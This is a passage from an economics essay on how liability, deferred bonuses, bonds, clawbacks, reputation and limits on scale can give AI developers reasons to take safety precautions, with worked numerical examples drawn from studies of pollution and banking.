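In later work, Alberini and Austin compared toxic spills across US states from 1987 to 1995, when many states adopted strict liability for cleaning up contaminated sites. States with worse spills were more likely to adopt it, so simple comparisons hid its benefits. After they allowed for this, strict liability appeared to make spills less severe, though its effects differed between large and small firms. Another version of the paper suggests that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily becoming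 more numerous. If so, counting firms would miss much of the shift in risk.

*Liability and organizational choice* reports that oil firms contracted out less as liability rose after the Exxon Valdez spill. It attributes this to the fact that a contractor with no assets to lose takes too little care, and the resulting accidents can cost the hiring firm more than it saves. Shell, however, announced after the spill that it would use independent contractors to carry its crude oil, which Hansmann and Kraakman cite as an attempt to escape liability.

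*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) provides the best evidence that protection from liability reduces care. It uses a US Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, about who pays to clean up toxic sites when a subsidiary is insolvent. Before the decision, courts in some regions could make a parent company pay if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to do so. Afterwards, the parent had to pay as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting facility. Courts in other regions already applied a similarly narrow test, so the decision changed little there.

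Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions before and after the decision. Their sample covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They made comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals, so differences between companies or products are less likely to explain the results.

In the five years after the decision, toxic ground pollution rose by 5–9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to other plants. These plants also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Akey and Appel found no detectable change in output or employment, so the extra pollution seems to come from less care rather than more production. The effect was concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, as the judgment-proof model predicts, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary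 cannot pay.

An increase of 5–9% is much milder than the all-or-nothing choice in the running example. The parents could still lose their investments in their subsidiaries, and they had reasons besides the cleanup law to limit pollution. Factory pollution is also frequent and measurable, unlike a rare disaster. The study therefore supports the direction of the effect for AI developers but provides little evidence of its size.

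The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a larger figure from a study of chemical companies, in which one additional layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence of causation, because companies with dirtier operations may have chosen to add more layers.

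### What an AI developer can lose

The largest AI developers can probably meet the $333 million threshold for the $1 billion harm in the running example. A start-up, or a small team that modifies someone else's published model, may well be unable to. When harms are rarer and larger, the threshold is harder for large developers to meet too.

A developer's market value is a poor guide to what it can pay, because it is mostly investors' estimate of future profits, which a court cannot seize. Victims can claim the developer's cash, investments and equipment, minus whatever lenders have a prior claim to. Any computers the developer rents belong to someone else, and its staff can leave, so victims cannot count on the value of either.

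The model may be the developer's most valuable asset, but the developer may be unable to sell it just after it has caused a disaster, and a regulator may forbid its use. A taxi medallion is different because another driver can use it the day after an accident.

A company with good prospects can raise cash against its future profits by selling new shares or borrowing, but only while investors expect those profits. A serious harm may change their minds just when the company needs the money. Suppose a developer has a market value of 50,000 and reachable assets of 3,000 (in millions, as before). Before any disaster, it could perhaps raise another 20,000. If its system causes a disaster and customers leave, its shares may be worth very little, and victims may get little more than the 3,000.

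A potential collapse in market value can still encourage precautions, because the developer's stake includes everything its owners lose when harm occurs, whether or not victims receive any of it. In the last row of the table above, effort required a stake of 33,333, far more than the reachable assets of 3,000. The owners would have enough reason to pay for the precautions if the disaster would wipe out the whole market value of 50,000, but not if it would cost them only half, or 25,000.

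The prospect of a fall in the share price may not be enough to make the developer take precautions. The shares fall only if people trace the harm to the developer, and during a long lag the current owners can sell to buyers who don't know about the skipped precautions. The managers who make safety decisions may own few shares, or hold options that pay off if a gamble succeeds and cost them nothing if it fails. Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came from firms whose executives' pay rewarded volatility.

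How much a developer stands to lose also depends on which company releases the system. If a large developer releases it through a thinly funded subsidiary, and courts treat the two companies as legally separate, claimants cannot reach the parent's other assets, though its reputation may still suffer.

### Harms beyond anyone's means

Some harms would exceed the assets of any company. Much smaller harms can also go partly unpaid, as American cleanup cases show. Akey and Appel list claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of what it had claimed.

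Hansmann and Kraakman propose that shareholders should pay for whatever harm a company cannot cover, each in proportion to their holding. This would put considerably more money at stake for a developer with wealthy shareholders. The amount victims could recover would still be limited, because shareholders can go bankrupt too. Jacob and Spaeter (2010) observe in *Large-scale risks and technological change* that the harm from the worst technological disasters could exceed the combined wealth of a firm and its owners, so even unlimited liability would not fully compensate victims.

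Jacob and Spaeter also find an exception to the usual case against limited liability. In their model, a firm chooses between an old technology and a safer, more expensive one, and the damage from an accident grows with output. When the potential damage is very large, a firm with plenty of capital can have more reason to switch to the safer technology under limited liability than under unlimited liability. A firm liable for all the damage may produce so little that the safer technology is not worth its cost. Under limited liability, the firm produces more and adopts the safer technology to protect its profits and capital. But the higher output makes an accident more damaging, so the switch is not always good for society.

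A developer can have some reason to take care even if it could pay for only a small part of an enormous harm. Suppose a system could cause a harm of $10 trillion, and a precaution that costs $10 million lowers the probability by 0.03 percentage points. The precaution reduces expected harm by $3 billion. Owners who would lose about $33 billion if the harm occurred, a third of one per cent of the total, would have enough at stake to justify the cost, and the owners of a very valuable developer might have that much to lose.

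Now suppose the developer can achieve this reduction only by postponing the release, which costs $1 billion. Postponing is still efficient because it saves three times what it costs. But it requires a stake of $3.3 trillion, and very few companies, if any, could lose that much. The threat of prison can add to what the people in charge stand to lose. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for injurers whose assets are too small, though he notes they are costly for society to impose.

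The most extreme harms might leave no working court to order a payment, or no survivors to receive one. A fine due only after such a catastrophe deters no one, however large it is. The developer's owners and staff would suffer with everyone else, which gives them a private incentive to take care, but their own losses would be a tiny part of the total. To strengthen that incentive, a contract would have to charge the developer before the catastrophe, for instance by penalizing near misses.

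## When to pay: deferral, clawback and bonds

In the running example, a stake of 333 is enough to make precautions worthwhile if the developer loses the money as soon as the harm occurs. If nobody can prove the harm for five years, a developer that discounts at 15% a year counts the loss at less than half its value. The stake then has to rise to 333 × e^(0.15 × 5), or about 706.

### Late damages

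Liability for the full harm of 1,000 still exceeds 706, so the developer takes the precautions if it expects to have the money. But it now refuses some more expensive precautions that society would want. Suppose the harm also occurs in year five. Cutting its probability by three percentage points is worth 23.4 to society today but saves the developer only 14.2. The developer therefore skips a precaution with this effect that costs 20, even though it is efficient.

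A court could correct this by multiplying damages by e^(Δr × t), where Δr is the gap between the two discount rates and t is the time from effort to payment. With a gap of 10 percentage points and a lag of five years, the multiplier is about 1.65, so the developer owes 1,649. The multiplier rises to 2.7 for a ten-year lag and 7.4 for a twenty-year lag.

When the harm occurs well before anyone can prove it, the court should first add interest at society's rate from the date of the harm. For a harm of 1,000 in the first week and payment in year five, interest raises the bill to 1,284, and the multiplier then raises it to 2,117.

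To set the multiplier, the court has to know the developer's discount rate. A large company that discounts at 8% needs a multiplier of only 1.16, and a multiplier of 1.65 would make it overspend on precautions. A higher multiplier also increases the amount the developer has to pay out of whatever it owns in year five.

A principal that doubts the developer will still have the money when harm is revealed can hold it from the start, either by delaying payment or by taking a deposit. It then has to decide how long to hold the money.

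### Why evidence improves with time

*Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2019) studies when to pay an agent whose single hidden choice has effects that show up over years. Its examples include fund managers, whose investments return money only when the fund sells them, and credit rating agencies, whose ratings become easier to judge as the loan ages.

The agent chooses high or low effort at the start, and high effort costs it Δk more. Signals such as defaults or performance reviews arrive over time. The principal commits in advance to a schedule of payments that can depend on everything observed so far. Payments cannot be negative, so the agent never has to give anything back. The agent's annual discount rate is Δr higher than the principal's, which makes delaying payment costly. To begin with, both sides are risk-neutral.

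The model measures the evidence in a record of signals by

L = 1 − (probability of the record under low effort) / (probability under high effort).

This is the bracketed term in Holmström's formula, applied to a whole record instead of a single outcome. It is close to 1 when the record practically proves high effort.

For an agent that chose high effort, L is a martingale, which means that its expected future value always equals its current value. New signals can spread out the possible values of L but cannot shift their average, so the highest value that L can reach never falls over time. Less formally, waiting cannot make the evidence worse because the principal could always ignore the later signals. This holds even if each new signal is noisier than the last. A company's share price ten years from now may reveal little about a decision made today, but the whole price history reveals at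 least as much as its first year.

Each dollar of expected pay that the principal attaches to a record adds L dollars to the agent's incentive. On any given date, a risk-neutral principal should therefore pay only if the record is the one with the highest L.

For safety effort, the best record will usually be one without harm. But Inderst and Opp give an example in which high effort makes success less likely in the first year and more likely later, so the best two-year record is a failure followed by a success. A developer that holds back a release for testing might have a poor first year for the same reason, and a contract that paid for good results every year would discourage the testing.

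### One date or two

Write I(t) for the highest L that any record can reach by date t. If the agent would gladly sign anyway, so that its participation constraint is slack, the principal's cost is lowest at the date that maximises

e^(−Δr × t) × I(t).

The principal needs only one payment date, and it delays that date as long as the strength of the evidence grows faster, in percentage terms, than the cost of delay. Stronger evidence lets the principal pay less, which reduces the agent's rent.

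When the agent has good alternatives and the participation constraint binds, the principal has to offer a package worth a fixed amount to the agent, so it cannot save on rent. It needs only enough evidence for that amount to induce effort and pays as soon as it has it, so a better-paid agent gets its money earlier.

Two payment dates can be better than one in this case if evidence arrives in bursts. Suppose some evidence of the developer's care appears in a system's first months, almost none in the next few years, and a lot during a later period of heavy use. An early payment then makes the contract attractive enough to sign, and a late payment can depend on the evidence from heavy use. A third date never helps, because each schedule has an average strength of evidence and an average cost of delay, and the principal can achieve the cheapest combination with at most two dates.

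### A payment date for latent harm

Suppose the system has a hidden flaw with probability 5% if the developer skips the precautions and 2% if it takes them. Flaws surface at a rate of λ a year, which means after 1/λ years on average. By date t, a share 1 − e^(−λt) of them have surfaced. When flaws are rare, I(t) is nearly proportional to that share, and the best payment date is close to

T = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λ/Δr).

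*Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2015) derives a more general formula for bank employees whose diligence affects how soon a deal goes bad. The formula reduces to this form when nearly all deals are of the safer kind.

With Δr at 0.10, the best time to pay is after about 3.6 years if λ is 0.5 and 6.9 years if λ is 0.1. The principal therefore pays before all the flaws have surfaced. The share that has surfaced by then is λ/(λ + Δr), which is 83% when λ is 0.5 and only 50% when λ is 0.1.

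The table shows what it costs the principal, in present value, to induce precautions costing 10 from a developer with nothing to lose. The principal pays a single bonus if no flaw has surfaced by the payment date.

| Payment date | Cost if flaws surface after 2 years on average | Cost if flaws surface after 10 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 929 | 3,864 |
| 3.6 years | 563 | 1,574 |
| 6.9 years | 675 | 1,320 |
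| 10 years | 894 | 1,415 |

Paying much too early costs more here than paying much too late, especially when flaws surface slowly. After one year, careful and careless developers have nearly identical records, so only a huge bonus tied to that small difference can motivate developers to be careful.

At the best payment date in the faster case, the contract costs the principal 563 but is worth 393 to the developer. The other 170 is lost because the developer has to wait for payment. The formula applies as long as the developer would accept a contract worth 393. If it required one worth 500, the best date would be earlier, at about 2.1 years.

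### Caps and risk aversion

A contract that pays only for the best record may require an enormous payment in an unlikely event. A principal who can't pay that much has to reward the next-best records too, and on more dates. Inderst and Opp find that later payments then require stronger evidence of effort, to justify the longer delay. In one of their examples, every project eventually fails and effort only postpones the failure. If payments are capped, the agent can still be paid for a while after a late failure, because the long period without failure was evidence of effort.

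Risk aversion also spreads payments out. The best contract then satisfies

e^(Δr × t) / u′(pay at t) = κ₁ × L + κ₂,

where u′ is the value to the agent of one more dollar and κ₁ and κ₂ are constants. This is Holmström's rule from earlier with a factor added for impatience. Because of that factor, the same evidence earns less the later it comes. For an agent with logarithmic utility and a Δr of 0.10, a record with a given L earns only 61% as much in year five as at the start.

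The usual assumption is that an agent becomes less averse to a given gamble as it gets richer. In that case, pay also becomes less sensitive to performance over time. A founder whose wealth is all in one start-up should therefore receive some pay early, even though the evidence is still weak. This result assumes that the agent cannot save privately, and a founder who can save would be harder to motivate with this kind of schedule.

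### Bonus, bond or clawback

A principal can put the developer's money at stake by deferring a promised bonus, taking a bond that the developer forfeits if harm comes to light, or paying now and clawing the money back later. The table compares the three options in the running example, where harm can be proved only in year five. The clawback column assumes that the developer would have received the pay anyway.

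| | Deferred bonus | Bond | Clawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum needed | 706 in year five | 550 now, growing to 706 | 706 in year five |
| Who holds the money | principal | principal or trustee | developer |
| Loss from waiting | 212 | 216 | none |
| Rent to a careful developer | 317 | none | none |

The bond earns 5% interest, but the developer discounts at 15%. A deposit of 550 that it is sure to get back in year five is worth about 333 to it today, so the delay alone costs it about 216. Precautions and the 2% chance of forfeiture bring the total cost to about 233. If the release would earn less than that, the developer stays out of the market.

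The loss of 216 is also far more than the precautions are worth, since they leave society only about 13 better off after their cost if the harm occurs in year five. But the stake needed does not depend on the size of the harm. If the harm were 20,000 instead of 1,000, the same bond would be enough, the precautions would save 467, and the bond would be well worth its cost. Bonds therefore suit precautions that prevent far more harm than they cost. Bonds are also cheaper for a developer that would have kept the money in safe assets anyway.

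When flaws surface gradually, the principal can also choose how long to hold the bond. If flaws take two years to surface on average, the smallest bond that works is 572, held for 3.6 years, and waiting to get it back costs the developer 172. A one-year bond has to be 936, but the wait costs only 89. A developer with plenty of capital should prefer the one-year bond, while one that can barely raise 572 needs the 3.6-year bond. A ten-year bond is worse than the 3.6-year bond because it has to be larger, at 912, and the wait costs more, at 577.

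#### Collecting the money

A clawback loses no value to delay because the developer can use the money in the meantime. For the same reason, the money may be gone when the principal tries to reclaim it. The 15% discount rate already includes the risk of failure. If there is also an even chance that the owners will have paid the money out, the clawback has to double to about 1,411. Legal time limits can also end the claim before the harm is discovered.

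Banks have had this problem with their own staff. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, distinguish a clawback, which takes back pay a banker has already received, from a "malus", which cancels deferred pay still in an account. They consider the malus more relevant in practice, because banks struggle to recover money that an employee may have spent.

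A deferred bonus exposes the developer to the risk that the principal cannot pay. If the principal goes bankrupt in year four, a careful developer may get nothing. Hoffmann and colleagues mention that an escrow account, separate from a bank's own assets, could guarantee a bonus even if the bank failed. A trustee could hold a developer's bonus or bond in the same way.

#### Departures

A bonus or bond held by a trustee remains in place after the developer closes. If the developer dissolves in year two, the trustee still waits until year five before releasing anything to the developer's former owners.

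For individual staff, the terms on leaving matter as much as the length of the deferral. If deferred pay falls due on resignation, an employee who knows of a flaw can leave and collect the pay before the flaw surfaces. If resignation cancels the pay, careful employees lose money for reasons unrelated to safety, and the employer may push them out to avoid paying it. The pay should stay on its original schedule after the employee leaves. Even then, a new employer could undo the incentive by promising to cover any deferred pay the employee loses.

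#### Renegotiation

Once the developer has taken the precautions, both sides would prefer an immediate payment of 430 to the deferred bonus, which costs the principal 539 in present value but is worth only 327 to the developer. A developer that expects this deal will skip the precautions, since it gets the 430 either way. A bond has the same problem, because the two sides can agree to return part of it early.

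Impatience creates no such temptation with a clawback. A careful developer would pay at most 6.7 to escape a 2% chance of losing 706 in year five, but the claim is worth about 11 to the principal. A careless developer would pay up to 16.7, so the principal should be suspicious of any developer that offers more than 11 to be released from the clawback.

Inderst and Opp avoid this issue by assuming the principal can commit to the schedule. A law could supply some of that commitment. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that mandatory deferral could help a company board that cannot otherwise keep its long-term promises.

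#### The temptation to find fault

A principal that keeps the money when it finds harm has an incentive to find harm. Suppose it wrongly finds fault in one clean case in ten. A careful developer's chance of losing the money then rises from 2% to 11.8%. Because care now protects the developer less often, the sum at stake has to rise from 706 to about 784 to keep the incentive as strong.

An independent judge reduces this problem, and so does sending forfeited money to a public fund instead of the principal. With a clawback, the developer already has the money and the principal has to recover it, so the developer is the one with a reason to dispute valid findings and prolong the case.

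### Mandatory deferral in banking

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries required banks to defer bonuses and make them recoverable. In the UK, as of 2022, deferral periods ran from 3 to 7 years and clawback periods from 7 to 10. At Barclays, the rules covered 1,641 people in 2017.

A similar rule for AI developers would regulate how they pay their managers and researchers. The developer's shareholders would then be the principal, and the regulator would restrict the contracts those shareholders can write.

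Hoffmann and colleagues model this arrangement for a bank. The manager's hidden effort lowers the chance that the bank fails, and the bonus depends on the bank's survival. Shareholders want too little effort because they expect taxpayers to cover part of the loss from a failure. The regulator can make them pay the bonus later but cannot make them want more effort. Shareholders can respond by changing the size of the bonus, moving pay into salary, or asking for less effort.

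The deferral rule raises the amount shareholders must pay to induce any given level of effort. Effort rises only if the rule adds more to the cost of inducing low effort than to the cost of inducing high effort.

A moderate deferral rule reliably raises effort when managers have good alternatives. The manager's package then has a fixed value, so shareholders can get more effort only by basing pay on stronger, later evidence. Contracts for high effort therefore pay out later than contracts for low effort. A minimum deferral period slightly longer than the bank would have chosen makes low-effort contracts more expensive without affecting high-effort ones, so the simplest response for shareholders is to ask for more effort.

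When managers' alternatives are poor, even a small increase in deferral can reduce effort. It raises effort only if evidence accumulates proportionately faster at higher levels of effort, and a regulator may find it hard to tell whether it does. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* had similarly found that, for employees who also bring in deals, mandatory deferral increased diligence when the bank had to pay a lot to get deals and reduced it otherwise.

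Long deferral periods always backfire in the 2022 model. More effort requires a bigger bonus, and a bigger bonus costs more to delay. As the mandatory period grows, the effort that shareholders choose to induce eventually falls towards zero.

For example, suppose care costs a manager at an AI developer 0.1 ($100,000) and has the same effect on flaws as before, and that flaws surface after two years on average. All the costs in the table of payment dates then shrink by a factor of a hundred. If care saves the owners 7 in liability and lost business, they will induce it with a bonus after 3.6 years, which costs them about 5.6. Under a ten-year rule, inducing care costs 8.9, more than it saves, so they offer a flat salary and accept the carelessness.

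In the model, a clawback requirement adds nothing to mandatory deferral if it covers only bonuses, because shareholders who must wait until year four to pay a bonus will already make it depend on survival until then. Shareholders can also move pay into salary, which the rule doesn't cover, and Hoffmann and colleagues cite evidence that banks did this. Extending the clawback to salaries prevents that shift. If managers have good enough alternatives, shareholders then have to induce at least a minimum level of effort, and the right deferral period can lead shareholders to choose the level that is best for society given that effort is hidden.

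To set that period correctly, a regulator must know how quickly evidence arrives and what each group of employees could earn elsewhere. A single period for traders, risk managers and chief executives will probably backfire for some of them. In a summary of their work for a Harvard Law School forum, Hoffmann and colleagues therefore recommend capital requirements first. Shareholders with more of their own money at risk have a reason to write better contracts themselves. Deferral then supplements capital requirements when the regulator cannot raise them far enough.

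These results come from a theoretical model, not from data on bank failures, but the argument also applies to AI. Leading AI researchers have excellent job alternatives, which favours moderate deferral. But if a developer's owners would bear little of the harm themselves, a rule about managers' bonuses doesn't correct the owners' incentives.

### Contracts that the client can end at any time

In the contracts discussed so far, the parties know in advance when the contract will end. But customers of AI services can often cancel whenever they like, and may do so because of what they have seen. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, October 2026) shows that this can make otherwise sensible payment rules fail.

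Velasevic and colleagues model a provider that can answer requests with an expensive, high-quality AI model or secretly use a cheaper one. The client sees only how good each answer is. If the client pays for each success and has only one hard problem, it may leave as soon as the provider solves it. The provider then receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it picks the one that reaches a success most cheaply. In the leaderboard data they use, Claude Opus 4.1 solves 61% of a set of programming tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solves 50%, but Opus costs about 3.4 times as much, so a provider paid for each success would use Sonnet.

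Another rule pays a large sum only if every answer is good. For a contract of fixed length with pass-or-fail answers, this rule has the lowest expected cost. But if the client stays until the first bad answer, the record at exit always contains a failure, so the provider is never paid and has no incentive to use anything better than the cheap model.

The solution is to pay according to the evidence accumulated by the time of exit. Let M be the probability of the observed record under the cheap policy divided by its probability under the expensive one. The contract pays a fixed sum if M is at most 1 and nothing otherwise. Velasevic and colleagues prove that no other rule works for every permitted way of leaving with a smaller maximum payment. The sum required is the largest value, over all those ways of leaving, of

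(what the provider saves by cheating) / (how far apart the two policies' records are).

The denominator is the total variation distance, the largest gap between a set of records' probability under one policy and its probability under the other. In the running example without a lag, the saving is 10 and the distance is 0.03, so the ratio is again about 333.

Such contracts are harder to use for safety, because a developer that skips its safety tests saves the full 10 before release. In the AI service, the provider saves only a little on each answer, so it has little chance to cheat a client that leaves early. Suppose flaws surface after two years on average. Under the formula, even ignoring discounting, the sum required is about 847 if the principal can settle after one year and about 8,170 if it can settle after one month. A safety contract therefore needs a minimum term, even if either side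 can end it freely after that.

Velasevic and colleagues also offer a version for clients who don't know how often each AI model succeeds. It needs only a promised level of quality. An auditor keeps a score that starts at 1, rises after each failure and falls after each success, and the provider gets paid if the final score is at most 1. With a promise of 61% success and the best weights for telling Opus from Sonnet, each failure multiplies the score by about 1.28 and each success by about 0.82.

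That cut-off is harsh because an honest provider with slightly bad luck gets nothing. Under a more lenient contract, the client could withhold payment only if the score exceeds 20. An honest provider would then lose its payment at most 5% of the time, no matter when the client chose to leave, but the payment would have to be larger to deter cheating.

This kind of leniency requires many signals. An AI service might produce thousands of answers in a month, enough for a cheating provider's score to pass 20. In the running example, the only signal is a harm that is 2.5 times as likely without precautions as with them. A single harm can raise M to at most 2.5, so a contract with a cut-off of 20 would always pay the careless developer.

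Velasevic and colleagues tested their contracts by calculation on the leaderboard data, not on real providers. A contract designed to make a provider choose Claude Sonnet 4.5 over one older model also made it prefer Sonnet 4.5 to every other Claude model on the leaderboard. This result is encouraging but not guaranteed in other cases, because in their simulated examples a contract that deterred one bad option could fail to deter another that was both less accurate and more expensive. The theory also assumes that the client has enough bargaining power to set the terms, which a small customer of a large AI developer usually lacks.

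## Continuing relationships: reputation and reduced scale after harm

A customer too small to dictate contract terms can still stop buying. If enough customers would leave a developer that skimps on safety, the developer risks losing sales even when no court orders it to pay damages. A regulator has similar power over a developer that needs its permission to operate.

### Reputation as a stake

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) studies a market in which no court enforces promises about quality. Buyers cannot judge a product before they buy it, but if a firm cheats one buyer, all the others know by the next period and none trusts the firm again.

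Even the threat of losing customers is not enough to keep firms honest. Competition normally pushes the price down to the cost of production, so a firm expects no profit from future sales and loses nothing when its customers leave. It therefore cheats, and buyers who foresee this refuse to pay for high quality. Klein and Leffler's solution is a higher price, which gives the firm future profits that it would lose by cheating.

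A revelation lag raises the profit required. Suppose a developer earns a margin of m a year after paying for safety, and skimping would save it another c a year. Customers find out T years after the skimping starts and then leave for good. If the developer discounts at rate r, staying honest is worth m/r. Skimping brings in m + c for T years and nothing afterwards, which is worth (m + c)(1 − e^(−rT))/r. Honesty is at least as profitable if

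m ≥ c × (e^(rT) − 1).

The comparison assumes that a developer that starts skimping continues for all T years, because it will lose its customers anyway.

| Lag before customers find out | Margin needed at a discount rate of 8% | Margin needed at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% of the safety cost | 4% |
| 1 year | 8% | 16% |
| 5 years | 49% | 112% |
| 10 years | 123% | 348% |

If precautions cost 10 a year, a developer that discounts at 15% needs a margin of 1.6 a year when the lag is one year and 11.2 a year when it is five.

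Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derives the same premium and explains why competition does not remove it. A new firm has no reputation, so at first it must sell high-quality goods at the price of low-quality ones, and the later premium only repays that loss.

Competition can also use up the premium through spending that firms cannot recover. In Klein and Leffler's account, firms attracted by the premium spend money on things like advertising or an expensive sign, and this spending serves as collateral because it is wasted if customers leave. A firm's incentive to stay honest therefore depends on the price minus the costs it could avoid by leaving the market. An AI developer that will never recover what it spent on training a model may still earn a good margin over its running costs, and it would lose that margin if customers left.

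### Where reputation is weak

The condition above assumes that skimping is always detected. Shapiro mentions that buyers may fail to detect safety features even after purchase. If they notice quality in only one year out of ten, the premium has to be ten times as large, so a one-year lag requires a premium of 162% of the safety cost instead of 16%.

In the running example, customers learn of skimping only through harm. If no court makes the developer pay, the whole stake of 333 has to come from lost future business, or 706 if the harm is revealed in year five. At a discount rate of 15%, a business must earn about 106 a year forever to be worth 706.

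Customers also have to hear about the harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and half of the incidents involved a type of risk the company never disclosed. The incidents came from public databases, so customers could have learned of them elsewhere, but the sample would miss harms that never reached the press.

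Customers who learn of the harm may not care, because it happened to someone else. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that the people harmed by AI are often not its users. Pollution also often harms people who aren't the company's customers, and the evidence that it leads to reputational penalties is weak. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed this and again found no significant reputational penalty, on average, in more recent data. Reputation therefore probably adds little to legal penalties when the harm is to bystanders.

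Klein and Leffler also assume that a cheating firm cannot return to the industry under a new name. Researchers who leave a disgraced AI developer can start another one, although they may have to earn customers' trust again. If everyone knows when a firm will close, no premium will stop it from cheating. The firm will cheat in its last period because it has no later sales to lose, so buyers won't pay for quality then. The firm therefore has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Reputation can survive if the closing date is uncertain.

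Expected growth makes reputation a stronger incentive. If the developer's business and its safety costs both grow by 10% a year, a five-year lag requires a margin of 28% of the safety cost instead of 112%. If both shrink by 10% a year, the required margin is 249%. A developer that expects a rival to take its customers soon has much less reason to protect its reputation.

A high margin can also make cheating more attractive, because a cheating firm earns it on every extra unit it sells. Klein and Leffler think this rarely matters. With an interest rate of 5% per period, some price will keep a firm honest unless cheating lets it expand its sales by more than 20 times. But with a five-year lag and a discount rate of 15%, the limit is an expansion of about 90%. An AI service can grow by that much in far less than five years. If skimping on safety lets the developer release sooner and win that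 many customers, no margin will keep it honest. The problem is smaller if the developer has to cut its price to attract them.

A minimum standard helps because it limits how much a developer can save by skimping. If a regulator can verify 6 of the 10 units that a developer should spend each year, only the other 4 depend on reputation, and the margin needed with a five-year lag falls from 11.2 to 4.5.

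### Shrinking the firm

Customers can usually only stay or leave, but a principal that controls both a developer's pay and its scale can punish in smaller steps. *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, by Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, works out the best contract for adjusting pay and scale in firms such as refineries and banks, which can cause large but infrequent losses.

In the model, a firm of size X operates indefinitely. Losses arrive at random, at a rate of λ a year if the agent running the firm takes care and λ + Δλ if it does not. The principal sees the losses but not whether the agent takes care. Profits, the damage from each loss and the agent's gain from skimping on care (B a year per unit of size) are proportional to X. The agent has no money of its own, so the principal bears the losses. The agent is more impatient than the principal.

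The principal creates incentives through W, the present value of everything the agent can still expect to receive. W resembles an account balance that grows while nothing goes wrong and drops after each loss. Over a short time dt, skimping gains the agent X × B × dt and raises the chance of a loss by Δλ × dt. The agent therefore takes care if and only if

drop in W at each loss ≥ X × B/Δλ.

In the running example, suppose precautions cost 10 a year and harm arrives at a rate of 5% a year without them and 2% with them. For a firm of full size, the drop must be at least 10/0.03, or about 333, which is the same stake as before. The best contract uses exactly this minimum, because a larger drop would bring the firm closer to the point where the principal has to shrink it, and shrinking a profitable firm gives up profit.

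That point exists because W cannot fall below zero. In a full-size firm, the agent must have at least 333 of W to forfeit when a loss occurs, and enough left afterwards to have a reason to prevent the next one. A full-size firm can therefore stay that size after a loss only if W was at least 667 beforehand. If W was lower, the principal shrinks the firm until the remaining W is enough for the new size.

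| W before the loss | W after the loss | Size allowed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 567 | 100% |
| 600 | 267 | 80% |
| 500 | 167 | 50% |
| 400 | 67 | 20% |

A firm that starts with a W of 900 keeps its full size after one loss, but a second loss right after it would reduce the firm to 70% of that size. If the agent discounts at 15% and the firm does not expand, about a year without a loss is enough to rebuild W from 567 to 667. A firm that has just shrunk needs about four years before it could absorb another loss without shrinking again.

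#### Pay and growth

The principal pays the agent nothing while the agent's record is poor. As W rises, the principal first lets the firm expand and later starts paying the agent a steady wage. A loss stops the pay at once, and further losses stop the expansion. Expansion comes first because it increases the total to be shared, which makes delaying pay less costly. But it also increases the gain from skimping, so unless expansion is very cheap, the principal allows it only once the agent has enough to lose.

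In the long run, the firm may shrink towards nothing or grow without limit, depending on how fast it can expand relative to how often losses occur. If expansion were cheap and losses came once every fifty years on average, growth of even 1% a year would outpace the cuts. In the running example, these results also require the firm to earn more than 150 a year after expected harm, assuming the principal discounts at 5%. A less profitable firm would have to shrink after every loss.

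*Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2008), an earlier presentation of the model, describes how a firm that cannot expand could implement the contract with ordinary financial arrangements. The firm holds W as a cash reserve. It pays a fixed amount per loss from this reserve, and an insurer covers the rest. If the reserve gets too low, the insurance contract requires the firm to shrink. Banking rules that tie a bank's size to its capital work in a similar way.

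### What to cut at an AI developer

For an AI developer, scale could mean the number of users or the range of actions its systems are allowed to take. The choice matters because shrinking a firm improves incentives in the model only if it reduces both the firm's gain from skimping on care and the size of the losses, without changing how many losses care prevents.

Many AI services probably do not work like this. If each user is a separate source of risk, halving the number of users makes harm half as frequent, not half as large. Testing a model before release may also cost the same for a thousand users as for a million. The table shows how much a developer must have at stake after its number of users falls by half, compared with 333 at full scale.

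| How the service works | Yearly saving from skimping | Reduction in yearly chance of harm from care | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs fall with users; each harm is half as large | 5 | 3 points | 167 |
| Costs fall with users; harm is half as frequent | 5 | 1.5 points | 333 |
| Costs are fixed; each harm is half as large | 10 | 3 points | 333 |
| Costs are fixed; harm is half as frequent | 10 | 1.5 points | 667 |

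Only the first row matches the model. In the last row, the cut doubles the stake needed, so a developer that has just lost part of its stake has even less reason to take care. Having fewer users still exposes fewer people to harm, but a regulator shouldn't count on it to make the developer more careful. Biais and colleagues expect their main results to hold under small departures from proportional costs, but a fixed testing cost is a large departure.

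Withdrawing a permission can work better. If a developer's AI agents destroy customers' files, the regulator can forbid the agents to delete anything. The developer then no longer needs the precautions meant to make deletion safe, so it cannot gain by skimping on them, and customers keep the other functions. The regulator can restore the permission after a long enough period without harm, much as the principal in the model lets the firm expand again. Staged autonomy for AI systems relies on a similar idea.

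### When losses come to light late

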